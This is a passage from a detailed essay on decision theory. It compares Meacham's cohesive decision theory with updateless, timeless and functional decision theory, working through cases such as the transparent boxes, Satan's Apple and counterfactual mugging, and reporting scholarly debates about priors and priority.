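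Such conflicts may not be limited to the two standard theories. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) considers the charge that both are inconsistent over time. It concludes that every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces similar trouble under the assumptions about the agent's beliefs that support the charge.

Each of the earlier problem cases breaks at least one of the assumptions behind the agreement result:

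| Case | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | The chance of seeing the million depends on what the agent would do on seeing it, and on seeing an empty box |
| Baseball bets | The chance of hearing "you will win" depends on how she would bet after hearing it |
| Satan's Apple and McGee's coin bets | There are infinitely many options and no best plan |
| Gretel's dart and Lin's ticket | There are infinitely many things she might learn, and the value of a plan is not a weighted average of its values after she learns them |
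| The two lottery tickets | She loses a memory, so she does not conditionalize |
| Ulysses | His utilities change |
| The walk to Aleppo or Damascus | For a causal decision theorist, each step is evidence about where Death is, which it cannot influence |

Meacham's rule can also correct evidential decision theory in cases where that theory loses the agent money, such as the baseball bets. Always betting on the Yankees is the best strategy by the agent's initial credences, so under the rule she should bet on them even after she hears that she will lose.

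### "Near enough" and Satan's Apple

Eve has no best strategy, because taking only the first *N* pieces of the apple is worth 1 − 1/2^*N*, which always increases with *N*. Meacham's convention for such cases permits any option whose value is within 1/10^*n* of the limit, for some large *n*. If the options' values have no upper limit, it permits any option worth at least 10^*n*. Where a best option exists, the agent still has to choose it or one equally good.

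Suppose the margin is a millionth of a unit. The nineteenth piece is 1/524,288 of the apple, which is more than the margin, so every acceptable strategy includes the first nineteen pieces. From the twentieth piece on, some acceptable strategies include the next piece and others don't. The rule lets Eve perform an act if any acceptable strategy prescribes it, so from then on she may take or refuse whatever Satan offers. Meacham accordingly says only that she is permitted to stop.

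This is enough for Meacham's argument against the Binding Principle, which needs only a rule that, unlike standard decision theory, doesn't require Eve to make the choices that get her expelled. But Eve can still get herself expelled without ever breaking the rule. When Satan offers the millionth piece, she can cite the strategy of taking two million. When he offers the two-millionth, she can cite the strategy of taking three million. Each of these strategies would keep her in the Garden, but she never finishes any of them. As *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* emphasizes, the values of the finite choices give no sign of the drop at the limit, so a standard based on closeness to 1 doesn't determine when she should stop.

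This also weakens the claim that the rule is self-recommending. Taking every piece is one way of following the rule, and that strategy is far from the best by her initial credences. Meacham also urges caution about the claim, but his reason is that the definition of "self-recommending" was designed for rules that use only current credences, utilities and acts.

One could require Eve to make all her choices from a single acceptable strategy. She would then have to stop somewhere, but whether she may take the next piece would depend on which strategy she had been following. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this kind of requirement on the whole sequence of choices. Alternatively, a convention could pick out one strategy for everyone, such as taking the first twenty pieces. Eve would then know when to stop, but she could fairly ask what is wrong with taking a twenty-first piece, since she would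 still stay in the Garden and would get slightly more apple.

### Following a plan that nobody made

Like a resolute agent, a cohesive agent keeps to a plan that was best at the outset even when another act looks better. But a resolute agent must have adopted the plan, so resolute choice gives no guidance to someone who first hears of the transparent boxes when she is already looking into them. Under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, she should still leave the $1,000, because the best strategy by her initial credences prescribes this whether or not she ever thought about it. Meacham stresses that the rule requires no willpower, plans or foresight, and no more of agents than standard decision theory does.

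The rule therefore covers people who had no time to prepare, but its defenders cannot justify it to them by appealing to an earlier commitment. Gauthier can argue that the farmer who receives help should return it because he gave his word. An agent who never made a plan breaks no commitment by taking the extra $1,000, so a defender of Meacham's rule has to explain why a strategy the agent never chose should govern what she does.

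Resolute choice also gives firmer guidance in Satan's Apple. As Meacham notes, if Eve has planned to stop at some point, then under the proposals of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen she must stop there. An actual decision to take a million pieces picks out one of the many acceptable strategies, which the cohesive score can't do.

### The costs Meacham admits

Meacham lists two counterintuitive consequences. One is that the evidential version recommends taking only the left-hand transparent box, even when it is visibly empty and $1,000 is available. Greene reports that Arntzenius called people who endorse one-boxing with transparent boxes "insane". From the initial standpoint, a cohesive agent facing the 99% predictor has only a 1% chance of seeing an empty box, so giving up the $1,000 in that case reduces her expected payoff by $10. If she were disposed to take it, the stingy predictor would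 leave her box empty every time. But an agent who already sees an empty box gains nothing by leaving the $1,000.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing current expected utility, the question assumes that standard decision theory is correct. If the question is why anyone should accept the cohesive rule, Meacham answers that we are justified in accepting it to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively correct. By this test, the empty box counts against the cohesive rule, just as Eve's expulsion counts against standard decision theory.

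The other drawback concerns the alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. Suppose an evening there without a drink is worth 10 to her, an evening at home is worth 5, and an evening of drinking is worth −50. If she thinks she is 90% likely to drink there, going has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−50) = −44, so she should stay at home under standard decision theory. Under Meacham's rule, she should go to the bar. The formula evaluates each strategy on the assumption that she will follow it, so going and not drinking scores 10, however likely she is to drink. By the same reasoning, Ulysses should sail past the Sirens without the rope, even though he expects to stay on their island if he does.

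A defender could restrict the rule to agents who are very unlikely to depart from it, but then it would not apply to people who doubt their self-control. She could instead treat the drinking as a chance event to plan around. This gives the right advice about the bar, but it is how a sophisticated chooser reasons. If Eve may also treat her later choices as fixed, she has no reason to refuse the next piece of apple. The defender therefore needs a way to distinguish lapses, which an agent should plan around, from choices that the agent can still be expected to make as the strategy prescribes.

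## Which earlier standpoint a plan is judged from

Meacham's formula scores strategies by the agent's "initial" credences and utilities, roughly those she had before she had any evidence. This is precise enough for most examples, but a plan can be judged from many earlier points, and which plan is best depends on the point chosen. Greene makes this complaint about Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement*, which requires an agent to do what it was best to plan at some earlier time but doesn't specify which time. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to take one box if it is judged from before the prediction, but two if it is judged from after.

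### Standpoints the agent has occupied

For Arntzenius and colleagues, the relevant earlier standpoint is the moment when Eve can bind herself. She compares the possible commitments using her credences and utilities at that time, and afterwards she has no choice left to make. This is ordinary decision theory applied to someone with more options, so nobody has to explain why a past opinion should govern a present choice. But it gives plans no authority over people who can't bind themselves. The result also depends on when the opportunity comes. An evidential decision theorist who can bind herself a minute before she looks into the transparent boxes commits to taking only the left-hand one, but if the opportunity comes a minute after she looks, she commits to taking both.

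McClennen judges a plan from the moment the agent adopted it. Greene compares this to dropping an anchor, to which her later choices stay attached. The plan is her own, and she judged it by credences she really had. But when she adopted it can be an accident. Suppose twins have the same evidence and values. One thinks about the transparent boxes at breakfast, before the prediction, and the other first thinks about them when she is looking inside. Both see a million dollars. On McClennen's view, the first twin should leave the $1,000 and the second should take it, though they now agree about everything that affects their payoffs.

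Meacham's first reading of "initial" takes the word literally, as referring to the first credences the agent ever had. This reading treats the twins alike, provided they started life with the same credences. He finds it uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to use the agent's first credences and not, say, her last. In his later work on belief, *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, he adds that some possible agents, such as someone who has always existed, have no first credences.

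First credences can also be foolish. In one of Meacham's examples, a person's first credence in an event is 0.25 although she is certain that its chance is 0.5. This violates the Principal Principle, David Lewis's norm that credences should match known chances. Suppose she later corrects her credence to 0.5, and someone then offers her a bet that pays $2 if the event happens and costs $1 if it doesn't. The bet is now worth $0.50 to her, but by her first credences it is worth −$0.25. If those credences don't treat her later change of mind as evidence about the event, the literal reading of the cohesive rule requires her to refuse the bet because of a mistake she has already corrected.

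### Standpoints that nobody needs to have occupied

Meacham prefers to treat the initial credences as something like the agent's ur-prior, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. An ur-prior doesn't depend on when she was born, what she believed then, or when she started planning.

He credits a third reading to Dennis Whitcomb, who suggested using the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. The rule would resemble "ideal observer" theories in ethics, which explain what is right by what an ideal judge would approve of. This reading also avoids foolish first credences, but it is unclear how much of the agent's situation the ideal subject shares. Her credences may already reflect what the boxes hold if she starts with the agent's evidence, and they are hard to distinguish from an ur-prior if she starts with none.

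The difference matters in a case in one of Meacham's footnotes, where the agent's first credences make her certain of what is in both boxes. She might be like the robot in Meacham's later paper, which has evidence in its memory when it is first switched on. Suppose she is certain that the left-hand box is empty. By her first credences, taking it alone is worth nothing and taking both is worth $1,000, so she should take both. An ur-prior leaves out this information, so with the stingy 99% predictor, taking only the left-hand box is still the best strategy under the evidential version of the rule, and she should leave the $1,000.

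Her inborn evidence has to be extraordinarily reliable to change the verdict. Suppose she starts with a report that the left-hand box is empty, from a source that is wrong 1% of the time whatever the box holds. If her strategy is to take only that box, the report is as likely to be wrong about a full box (0.99 × 0.01) as right about an empty one (0.01 × 0.99). That strategy is therefore worth $500,000, against about $1,100 for taking both boxes. Taking both is worth more only if the source is wrong less than about once in 100,000 reports.

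Meacham considers the objection that the agent who is certain from the start does badly by an objective standard, since the predictor might use a chance process that succeeds 99.9% of the time. He replies that if she doesn't know the chances, the objection relies on her ignorance. If she does know them, her first credences violate something like the Principal Principle, so it is unsurprising that she can expect to do badly by the chances. This reply is good if her certainty is groundless, but it is less convincing for the robot, which may have excellent evidence of how the chance process turned out. The usual forms of the principle make an exception for such evidence.

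The table gives the verdicts for the transparent boxes when strategies are scored evidentially. In the first two columns of verdicts, the agent's first credences leave open what the boxes contain.

| Standpoint | She considered the problem before the prediction | She first considers it while looking into the boxes | She was certain from the start that the left-hand box is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
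| A chance to bind herself | Left-hand box only, if the chance came before she looked | Both | Both |
| The adoption of a plan | Left-hand box only | Both | Both |
| First credences | Left-hand box only | Left-hand box only | Both |
| Ur-prior | Left-hand box only | Left-hand box only | Left-hand box only |

### Has the prediction already happened?

Ur-priors raise a further difficulty for the causal version of the rule, which favours one-boxing only if the prediction hasn't been made yet. Greene points out that someone without any evidence doesn't know what time it is, so the verdict depends on how likely her ur-prior makes it that the prediction is still to come.

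Let *p* be that credence, and suppose the predictor is almost perfect. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxing strategy gains about $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses $1,000 if it isn't. One-boxing is therefore better if *p* × $999,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000, that is, if *p* exceeds 0.001. Greene doubts that an ur-prior gives *p* any definite value. Even if it does, *p* could fall below 0.001 if the prediction came very early among the dates at which the agent might exist. The verdict would then switch to two-boxing, even though people whose decision theory recommends one-boxing would still get rich.

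First credences cause less trouble here, because a new agent may well know whether the prediction has happened. If it happened before she was born, the causal version implies that she should take both boxes. Greene could accept this, since he thinks such a case tests whatever produced the agent rather than her own rationality. On the evidential version, the date of the prediction doesn't matter. But Greene rejects that version because it implies that people shouldn't smoke in cases like the smoking gene.

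### What fixes an ur-prior?

Objective Bayesians hold that everyone has the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians allow people to have different ones. Examples usually hide this disagreement by stating the probabilities. As *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* notes about a closely related theory, people generally assume that the agent's prior equals the probabilities in the problem.

Without that assumption, what an agent should do can depend on her ur-prior. Under the cohesive rule, an agent who sees an empty left-hand box should leave the $1,000 if the predictor is stingy, but take it if the predictor is generous enough. If she doesn't know which kind of predictor she faces, she has to rely on her ur-prior, and it is hard to see what would make one ur-prior correct for someone with no evidence about predictors.

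Meacham's later paper asks what ur-priors are, though its subject is belief and not decision. It examines a rule called Ur-Prior Conditionalization, under which a person's credence in A should always equal her ur-prior for A conditional on the evidence E that she has at the time:

cr(A) = up(A | E)

One account identifies an agent's ur-prior with her first credences. Another, the functional account, counts any function as her ur-prior if conditionalizing it on her evidence at each time yields her actual credences at that time. She may therefore have many ur-priors. If she has had some piece of evidence all her life, then for any probability above 0, including 1, she has an ur-prior that assigns that probability to the evidence. The functional account therefore can't settle the case of the agent who has always known that the box is empty. Some of her ur-priors assign probability 1 to the box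 being empty and support taking both boxes, while others assign it a lower probability and can support taking one.

Meacham thinks the most promising account uses the person's *evidential standards*. These might be what she finds plausible apart from her evidence, or the credences she believes she should hold in light of various bodies of evidence. If her standards are irrational, she should use the rational ones that fit them best.

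This is a natural answer for someone who thinks that several ur-priors are rational, because the agent's own standards then determine which one to use. But her standards can change without new evidence, for example if she comes to value simplicity in a theory more and unification less. Meacham counts it as an advantage of his account of belief that it can allow for such changes. They are awkward for a theory of planning, because a plan that was best by her old standards may not be best by her new ones, so she could abandon it halfway without having learned anything.

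Similar trouble arises when two rational functions fit her standards equally well. Meacham shows that no formulation of the rule can hold her to the same function over time, tell her how to recover from past errors, and also avoid privileging one of the tied functions. Suppose a ticket costs $20 today and another $30 tomorrow, and pays $100 if some event happens. One of the tied functions gives the event a probability of 0.6, which makes the ticket worth $10 more than its full price, so she pays the $20 today. If she uses the other function tomorrow, which gives the event a probability of 0.25, paying the remaining $30 has an expected value of −$5, so she may drop out, having wasted $20.

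One could rule out ties by accepting Evidential Uniqueness, the thesis that each total body of evidence permits only one rational state of belief, since there would then be only one rational ur-prior. Meacham notes that defenders of the thesis still have to say what that ur-prior is. The role of ur-priors in belief is also disputed. *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* finds bleak prospects for justifying ur-prior conditionalization by the aim of having accurate credences. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues against the more general doctrine that present evidence alone settles what it is rational to believe.

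People also think of possibilities they had never considered. If someone's first credences gave no weight to reliable predictors, a strategy's score does not depend on what it prescribes for meeting one, so the literal reading permits her to do anything when she meets one. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that agents who become aware of a new possibility should revise their prior to include it and then reassess their plan. They are concerned that early AI systems might commit themselves to a policy before they have thought of everything relevant to it. The standpoint they recommend is partly new, since it includes possibilities the agent has only just thought of.

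### Present utilities and a guess about the past

Meacham gives a second formula, which depends only on the agent's present state of mind:

CoEU2(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

Each icᵢ is a credence function that might have been the agent's initial one, and cr(icᵢ) is her present credence that it was. Her present utilities, u, replace her initial ones. She scores a strategy by each candidate function and averages the scores, weighting each by cr(icᵢ). Meacham uses this rule to show that agents can avoid Eve's disaster without binding themselves. The rule has the same standard form as EDT and CDT, so nobody can dismiss it as a special kind of rule.

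An unlikely past standpoint can determine which option has the higher average. Suppose an agent sees that the left-hand box is empty and is 99% sure that her first credences already included this fact. She gives 1% credence to having started out ignorant of it, with the credences from the ordinary case. Taking only the left-hand box then scores 0.01 × $990,000 = $9,900, while taking both scores 0.01 × $11,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,100. By this measure, she should take only the empty box and give up the $1,000, even though she is 99% sure she never had the standpoint that favors doing so.

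The two formulas also disagree when values change. Suppose the person who at first cared only about the happiness of sentient beings now cares only about money, and has $1,000 that she could keep or give to an effective charity. The first formula ranks strategies by her initial utilities, so she should still give the money away. Under the second formula, she should keep it.

Many people will prefer the first verdict in this example because her original values were better. But the first formula also implies that an adult who began life caring mostly about sweets should still be serving that aim. The second formula avoids this, but it lets a plan lose its force when the agent's utilities change. Before Ulysses hears the Sirens, his present utilities favour the strategy of sailing unrestrained and then sailing on, so he does not have himself tied up. Once he hears them, his new utilities favour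 a strategy of staying, and he stays. Like Strotz's naive agent, he ends up on the island for good, although he foresaw what he would want and could have prevented it.

### Coordinating different agents

Cohesive decision theory coordinates what one agent does at different times. Meacham suggests extending this to different agents with a *global comprehensive strategy* (GCS), which assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. Each agent should do her own part in the global strategy with the highest score:

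GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) · u(wⱼ)

Here oupᵢ is a candidate for the objective ur-prior, the one that is correct for everyone, and cr(oupᵢ) is the agent's credence that this candidate is correct. The formula needs an objective ur-prior because with any other choice it would be unclear whose credences to use when judging a strategy for everybody.

The global rule gives Eve's advisors a reason to cooperate. They all want what is best for her, so they agree that a strategy on which only the first million recommend taking their pieces is far better than one on which they all do. But no strategy is best, so under Meacham's "near enough" convention the advisors could still get her expelled without breaking the rule, just as Eve could when she chose alone.

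Agents with different aims may not cooperate, because each applies the formula using his or her own utilities. Gauthier's farmer is indifferent to how his neighbour fares, so in his best global strategy she helps him and he gives nothing in return. If she is equally indifferent, her best strategy reverses the roles. If each follows his or her own best strategy, neither helps the other. An objective ur-prior makes them agree about probabilities, but they would also need to agree about which outcomes are better.

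### Credences the agent no longer holds

One might ask why an agent should obey credences she no longer holds. Meacham replies that this challenge begs the question if it assumes that reasonable acts maximize current expected utility. He adds that if "reasonable" instead means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent who follows the theory is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences, because her strategy takes them into account.

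This answers a critic who relies on the whole of standard decision theory, but a critic can rely on much less. Someone looking into an empty left-hand box knows that she will get nothing if she takes it alone and $1,000 if she takes both. The critic needs only the principle that an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring her should choose the outcome she prefers. Evidential and causal decision theorists both accept this principle, as do people who choose by the worst case. A defender of the cohesive rule has to reject it. She can say that it ignores the plan the act belongs to, but she must then explain why the plan still matters. Pointing out that the critic has assumed the principle doesn't explain that.

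The phrase "no longer holds" also covers two different changes. The person who corrected her credence from 0.25 to 0.5 has rejected her old opinion, and it would be strange for it to keep governing her choices. An agent who has only looked into a box can still think that her earlier credences were the right ones to have without the new evidence. If she conditionalized, the ratios between her credences in the remaining possibilities have not changed. The complaint about abandoned credences is therefore much stronger against the literal reading than against an ur-prior based on standards she still accepts. But even that ur-prior gives most of its weight to situations in which the box is full, and she can see that it is empty.

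## From 2009: updateless decision theory and its likeness to Meacham's rule

While Meacham was finishing his paper, people outside academic philosophy were working towards a very similar rule on LessWrong, a discussion site Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. Many of them wanted to know how an artificial agent should make decisions. *Timeline of decision theory* lists two steps from that year. In March, Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging, a problem in which an agent who wins a coin toss receives money only if she would have paid after losing. On 13 August, Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which describes what others later called updateless decision theory (UDT).

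### A decision as the output of a program

Dai asks readers to put themselves in the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S. It has access to its own source code and to a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It must return a string Y, and that output is the decision. The procedure has three steps:

1. The programmer gives S a list of programs, each a way the universe might be, and a utility function for how those programs run. The programs that matter contain S as a part.
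2. On receiving X, S considers each possible output Y and estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on that input.
3. S returns the output with the highest expected utility, Σ P_Y(E) · U(E). Here E is a list of histories, one for each program, and P_Y(E) is the probability of that list if S returns Y.

The second step includes more than the effects of the AI's own movements. If another program always gives the same output as S, then what S returns on X also determines what that program returns on X. Dai calls such results the logical consequences of the choice.

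The procedure never conditionalizes on X. A program that never runs S on X, and doesn't otherwise depend on what S would return, adds the same amount to every output's score, so it doesn't affect which output is chosen. Dai shows with an urn of five red and five white balls that this can have the same effect as updating. Before each draw, S outputs a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. If the first ball is red and S then outputs p, its expected score for the second draw, over the orders of balls that begin with red, is 4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p). This is highest at p = 4/9, which is also what conditionalization gives. S's output after a white ball doesn't affect this sum, so the urn meets the conditions under which Meacham's rule and the standard theories agree.

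Dai leaves large parts of the proposal open. No agent knows every mathematical truth, so S can't be certain of the logical consequences of its outputs. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies probabilities for them. He doesn't say how the subroutine would work, or how to turn preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He treats maximizing expected utility as a placeholder until someone works out how to handle mathematical uncertainty.

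### From single outputs to whole policies

The first version of UDT scores only the possible outputs for the input that has arrived. In February 2010 Dai replaced it with UDT1.1, which scores whole policies. In a passage quoted in *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, he explained that he had often described UDT as finding the best overall function from inputs to outputs, assuming that choosing the best output for each input would amount to the same thing.

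Choosing the best answer to each input separately doesn't always produce the best policy. Dai's counterexample is a coordination game between two identical agents who want the same result but receive different inputs. One copy receives "1" and the other "2", and they win $10 only if one answers A and the other B. Each copy's better answer depends on what the other will say, and knowing that they reason alike doesn't help them to answer differently. But if each copy scores whole policies, it can find one that works, such as "A on 1, B on 2".

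McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised procedure formally. Before receiving any input, the algorithm scores every mapping f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

M(f, E) is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that the programs run as E describes if the agent implements f. The algorithm selects a mapping f\* with the highest score and from then on returns f\*(X) for any input X. Meacham's formula for cohesive expected utility has the same form as this score. Both multiply the utility of each way things might go by its probability, supposing the agent follows a given policy.

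The two rules treat ties differently, though. Meacham's permits any act that one of the best strategies prescribes, whereas McAllister's algorithm settles on a single mapping. In the coordination game, "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are equally good, so if each copy followed a rule as permissive as Meacham's, the first could rely on one policy and the second on the other, and both would answer A. Two copies that use McAllister's algorithm and break ties in the same way settle on the same mapping. The algorithm can't handle Satan's Apple as it stands. A version that accepted a policy near enough to the limit would stick to that policy, so Eve would have to stop at a definite piece, which Meacham's rule never requires.

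### Who was first?

Meacham's dates are earlier than Dai's. The journal reports receiving his paper in 2008, though that version may not have contained the cohesive rule. His draft is dated 20 May 2009, nearly three months before Dai's post and nine months before UDT1.1. Neither author seems to have known of the other's work. Meacham cites only academic publications, and Dai presents his proposal as a synthesis of ideas from the forum and a few of his own.

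Meacham and Dai also had different aims. Meacham needed a counterexample for his argument about binding, while Dai wanted to know what code a decision-maker should have. A programmer naturally evaluates whole policies in advance, since writing the code means choosing one. A person looking into an empty box has no programmer, so she may need a further reason to follow the policy a good programmer would have chosen for her.

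### Five points of comparison

UDT1.1 and Meacham's rule both evaluate complete policies, but the policies take different inputs. A policy in UDT1.1 assigns an output to each string of memories and sensory data, so it can prescribe different acts after two observations that leave the agent with the same credences. Meacham's comprehensive strategies can't do this, because they respond to what the agent has observed only through her credences, utilities and available acts.

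LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy as the one that is best by the agent's prior beliefs. A program's prior is easy to locate because it is the weights that the programmer built in. One comment under Dai's post makes the programmer's role explicit by suggesting that the program S should return whatever its creator would have written next to the input X in a giant table of the best output for every possible input. For people, "the prior" is as unclear as Meacham's "initial credences" and has the same possible meanings, from a person's first credences to an ur-prior.

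Meacham's formula allows causal or evidential supposition, and Dai adds logical dependence. The difference matters if the prediction in Newcomb's problem was made before the agent was born, because the causal version of Meacham's rule then favours taking both boxes. But if the predictor ran a copy of her decision algorithm, the prediction still depends logically on what that algorithm returns, no matter how long ago the predictor ran it. Greene's worry that an ur-prior may not settle whether the prediction is still to come therefore doesn't arise.

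Meacham attaches a utility to each possibility separately. Dai lets the agent value combinations of possibilities, so her preferences about one possible universe can depend on what happens in another. When her preferences about each universe are independent of the others, Dai's method reduces to ordinary probabilities and utilities. UDT is more restrictive in another respect. Its utility function ranks descriptions of how whole programs might run, and none of these descriptions marks one of the agent's copies as "me". Someone who has been duplicated and wants the money to go to herself, whichever copy she is, has what Dai calls indexical values. Dai has said that UDT rules out such values through an assumption he did not entirely intend, and that it is unclear how to drop the assumption without losing the theory's appeal.

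Meacham treats the agent as an individual who faces decision problems, while Dai treats it as an algorithm that may run in many places at once, including inside a predictor. Meacham's global rule also coordinates different individuals, even when their reasoning has nothing in common, whereas logical dependence connects only agents whose decision procedures are related.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

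The logical view of the agent also appears in two related theories. One is timeless decision theory, which *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes at length. Its agent uses a causal diagram with an extra node for the abstract computation that produces her decision. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on that computation, so she takes one box.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with a gene that makes people likely to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses, lowering the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it. The gene doesn't depend on the agent's computation, so she should chew gum. Yudkowsky uses binding to show that the two problems differ even for a causal decision theorist, who would gladly bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction but would have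 no reason to bind herself to avoid gum.

An agent who follows timeless decision theory still chooses one act at a time, given what she knows at that point. The theory therefore shares UDT's logical view of the agent but not its use of the prior to judge choices. Meacham's rule uses the prior in this way but does not share the logical view.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present functional decision theory (FDT) as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Its formula is close to that of causal decision theory:

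U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

The sum runs over states of the world s, and o[a, s] is the outcome of act a in state s. G is a diagram of causal and logical influences. The expression do(FDT(P, G) = a) means that the agent imagines setting the output of her decision function to a and changing everything that depends on that output. A causal decision theorist would imagine changing only the act.

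Accurate prediction is not enough to create this dependence. A draft of the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who goes by eye colour alone, knowing that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. Under FDT, a blue-eyed agent who knows this should take both boxes, because her eye colour doesn't depend on her decision. Under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, she might have to take one. An ur-prior leaves out her eye colour, so if the correlation extends to people's strategies, the one-boxing strategy is evidence that her eyes aren't blue.

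Which credences FDT uses is less clear. The formula scores single outputs, as Dai's first version did, and doesn't specify initial credences. But as Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an agent who follows FDT in the transparent-box case ignores the fact that she can see the million. She asks what the box would contain if FDT recommended taking one box, and what it would contain if FDT recommended taking both. In that case, at least, she reasons as an updateless agent would.

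| | Cohesive decision theory | UDT1.1 | Timeless decision theory | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is evaluated | Comprehensive strategies | Mappings from inputs to outputs | Single outputs of a computation | Single outputs of a decision function |
| Credences | Initial credences or an ur-prior | The prior built into the program | Present credences | Not settled by the formula, but in effect earlier ones with transparent boxes |
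| Dependence | Causal or evidential | Logical | Logical and causal | Logical and causal |
| Utilities | Initial ones, or present ones in the second formula | Fixed in the program, for how whole programs run | The agent's, for outcomes | The agent's, for outcomes |
| The agent | An individual | An algorithm, wherever it runs | A computation | A decision function |

Soares and Levinstein knew of Meacham's paper but made little use of it. Their introduction names Meacham, Gauthier and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn among those who had proposed "related ideas". The journal draft repeats this sentence, adds a bibliographic note and doesn't mention Meacham again, so it never compares FDT with the cohesive rule. *The Journal of Philosophy* published their paper as Levinstein and Soares (2020).

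### Kollin and Dai on what was new

Sylvester Kollin, who has written about open-minded updatelessness with Macé and Clifton, made the comparison in an online discussion with Dai, probably in March 2024. Dai had remarked that academic philosophers had neither taken up his ideas nor rediscovered them. Kollin replied that philosophers had published similar ideas before Dai, citing McClennen's resolute choice and Meacham's rule. In his view, the causal version of cohesive decision theory is basically "updateless CDT" and the evidential version "updateless EDT", meaning that each applies the standard theory to whole policies, evaluated from the prior.

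Dai accepted this equivalence and said he had probably come across Meacham's paper before and forgotten it. But when another participant called cohesive decision theory "basically original UDT", Dai objected that it lacks the logical view of the agent. He said that nobody in the academic literature had combined that view with updatelessness before "Cheating Death in Damascus".

Kollin's best candidate for an earlier combination was a version of Meacham's rule that uses Spohn's form of causal decision theory, under which people should take one box in Newcomb's problem. But Spohn's paper is from 2012, and neither Meacham nor Spohn had proposed the combined theory, which Kollin pieced together from their papers. Dai had skimmed Spohn's paper and saw no sign of a logical view of the agent. On this evidence, philosophers had the idea of judging policies from an earlier standpoint before Dai did,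 but he was the first to combine it with logical dependence.

Dai also corrected Kollin's description of UDT as causal, saying that his own original version was closer to evidential decision theory. Dai had long disagreed with Yudkowsky, who preferred a causal approach, and by the time of the discussion Dai described himself as confused about the matter.

### Why philosophers have engaged so little

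Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who has worked on decision theory, gave one reason on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She said people had not written up functional, timeless and updateless decision theory as precisely as philosophers had the causal and evidential theories. She couldn't tell whether they were a genuine rival or only intriguing ideas that might one day lead to one. Dai largely agreed with this description of UDT. Neither he nor anyone else had found a rigorous formulation without serious open problems, and he disliked writing academic papers.

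Schwarz's objections to FDT are more specific. He refereed a paper on it by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. One of his objections is that the agent has to suppose that FDT gives a different output, which is impossible because a mathematical function can't return anything except what it does return. In a mathematical proof, anything that follows from a false supposition counts as true under it, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. Soares and Levinstein concede that there is no full theory of such suppositions, but they think it is clear enough how to apply them in their examples.

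The same problem undermines a formal argument for FDT. James Joyce proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain basic conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could easily adapt his theorem to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem requires credences to stay coherent under supposition. An agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of the axioms of arithmetic has incoherent credences.

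Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem, since that could easily be true. Meacham's formula uses a similar supposition, that the agent follows a given strategy, so the cohesive rule avoids the puzzle about impossible suppositions.

Supposing that FDT recommends a particular option also gives the agent apparent control over other people who follow FDT. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. He should therefore have the child according to FDT, but not according to the causal version of Meacham's rule, because his strategy has no influence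 on his father.

Other objections by Schwarz also apply to Meacham's rule. Functional decision theorists say that agents who follow their theory end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on whether one compares agents who face the same choice or also counts the choices others offer them because of their dispositions. Even on the second comparison, agents who follow the theory could do worse if someone set out to punish them for it. Another way to build agents who cooperate and resist blackmail, he says, is to give a causal decision theorist more concern for others, or more pride.

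None of this explains why philosophers have written so little about cohesive decision theory, which has a precise formula and appeared in a philosophy journal. Kollin suggested that they overlooked it because it plays a minor part in Meacham's paper, where it serves as a counterexample and its independent interest is mentioned only in a footnote. He also thought that most philosophers regard resolute choice as irrational or nonsensical, and they may well think the same of Meacham's rule.

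Kollin complained that discussions on LessWrong often conflate three questions: whether updatelessness is rational, whether people should build updateless AI systems, and whether advanced agents will become updateless. Dai agreed to some extent. He was unsure whether he himself should pay in counterfactual mugging, but more confident that people should build AIs that would pay.

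## Verdicts compared, from Newcomb's problem to counterfactual mugging

EDT, CDT, UDT and the two versions of Meacham's rule can differ on the standpoint from which to judge a choice, the kind of dependence that counts, and how to view the agent. Only UDT treats the agent as an algorithm that may run in several places.

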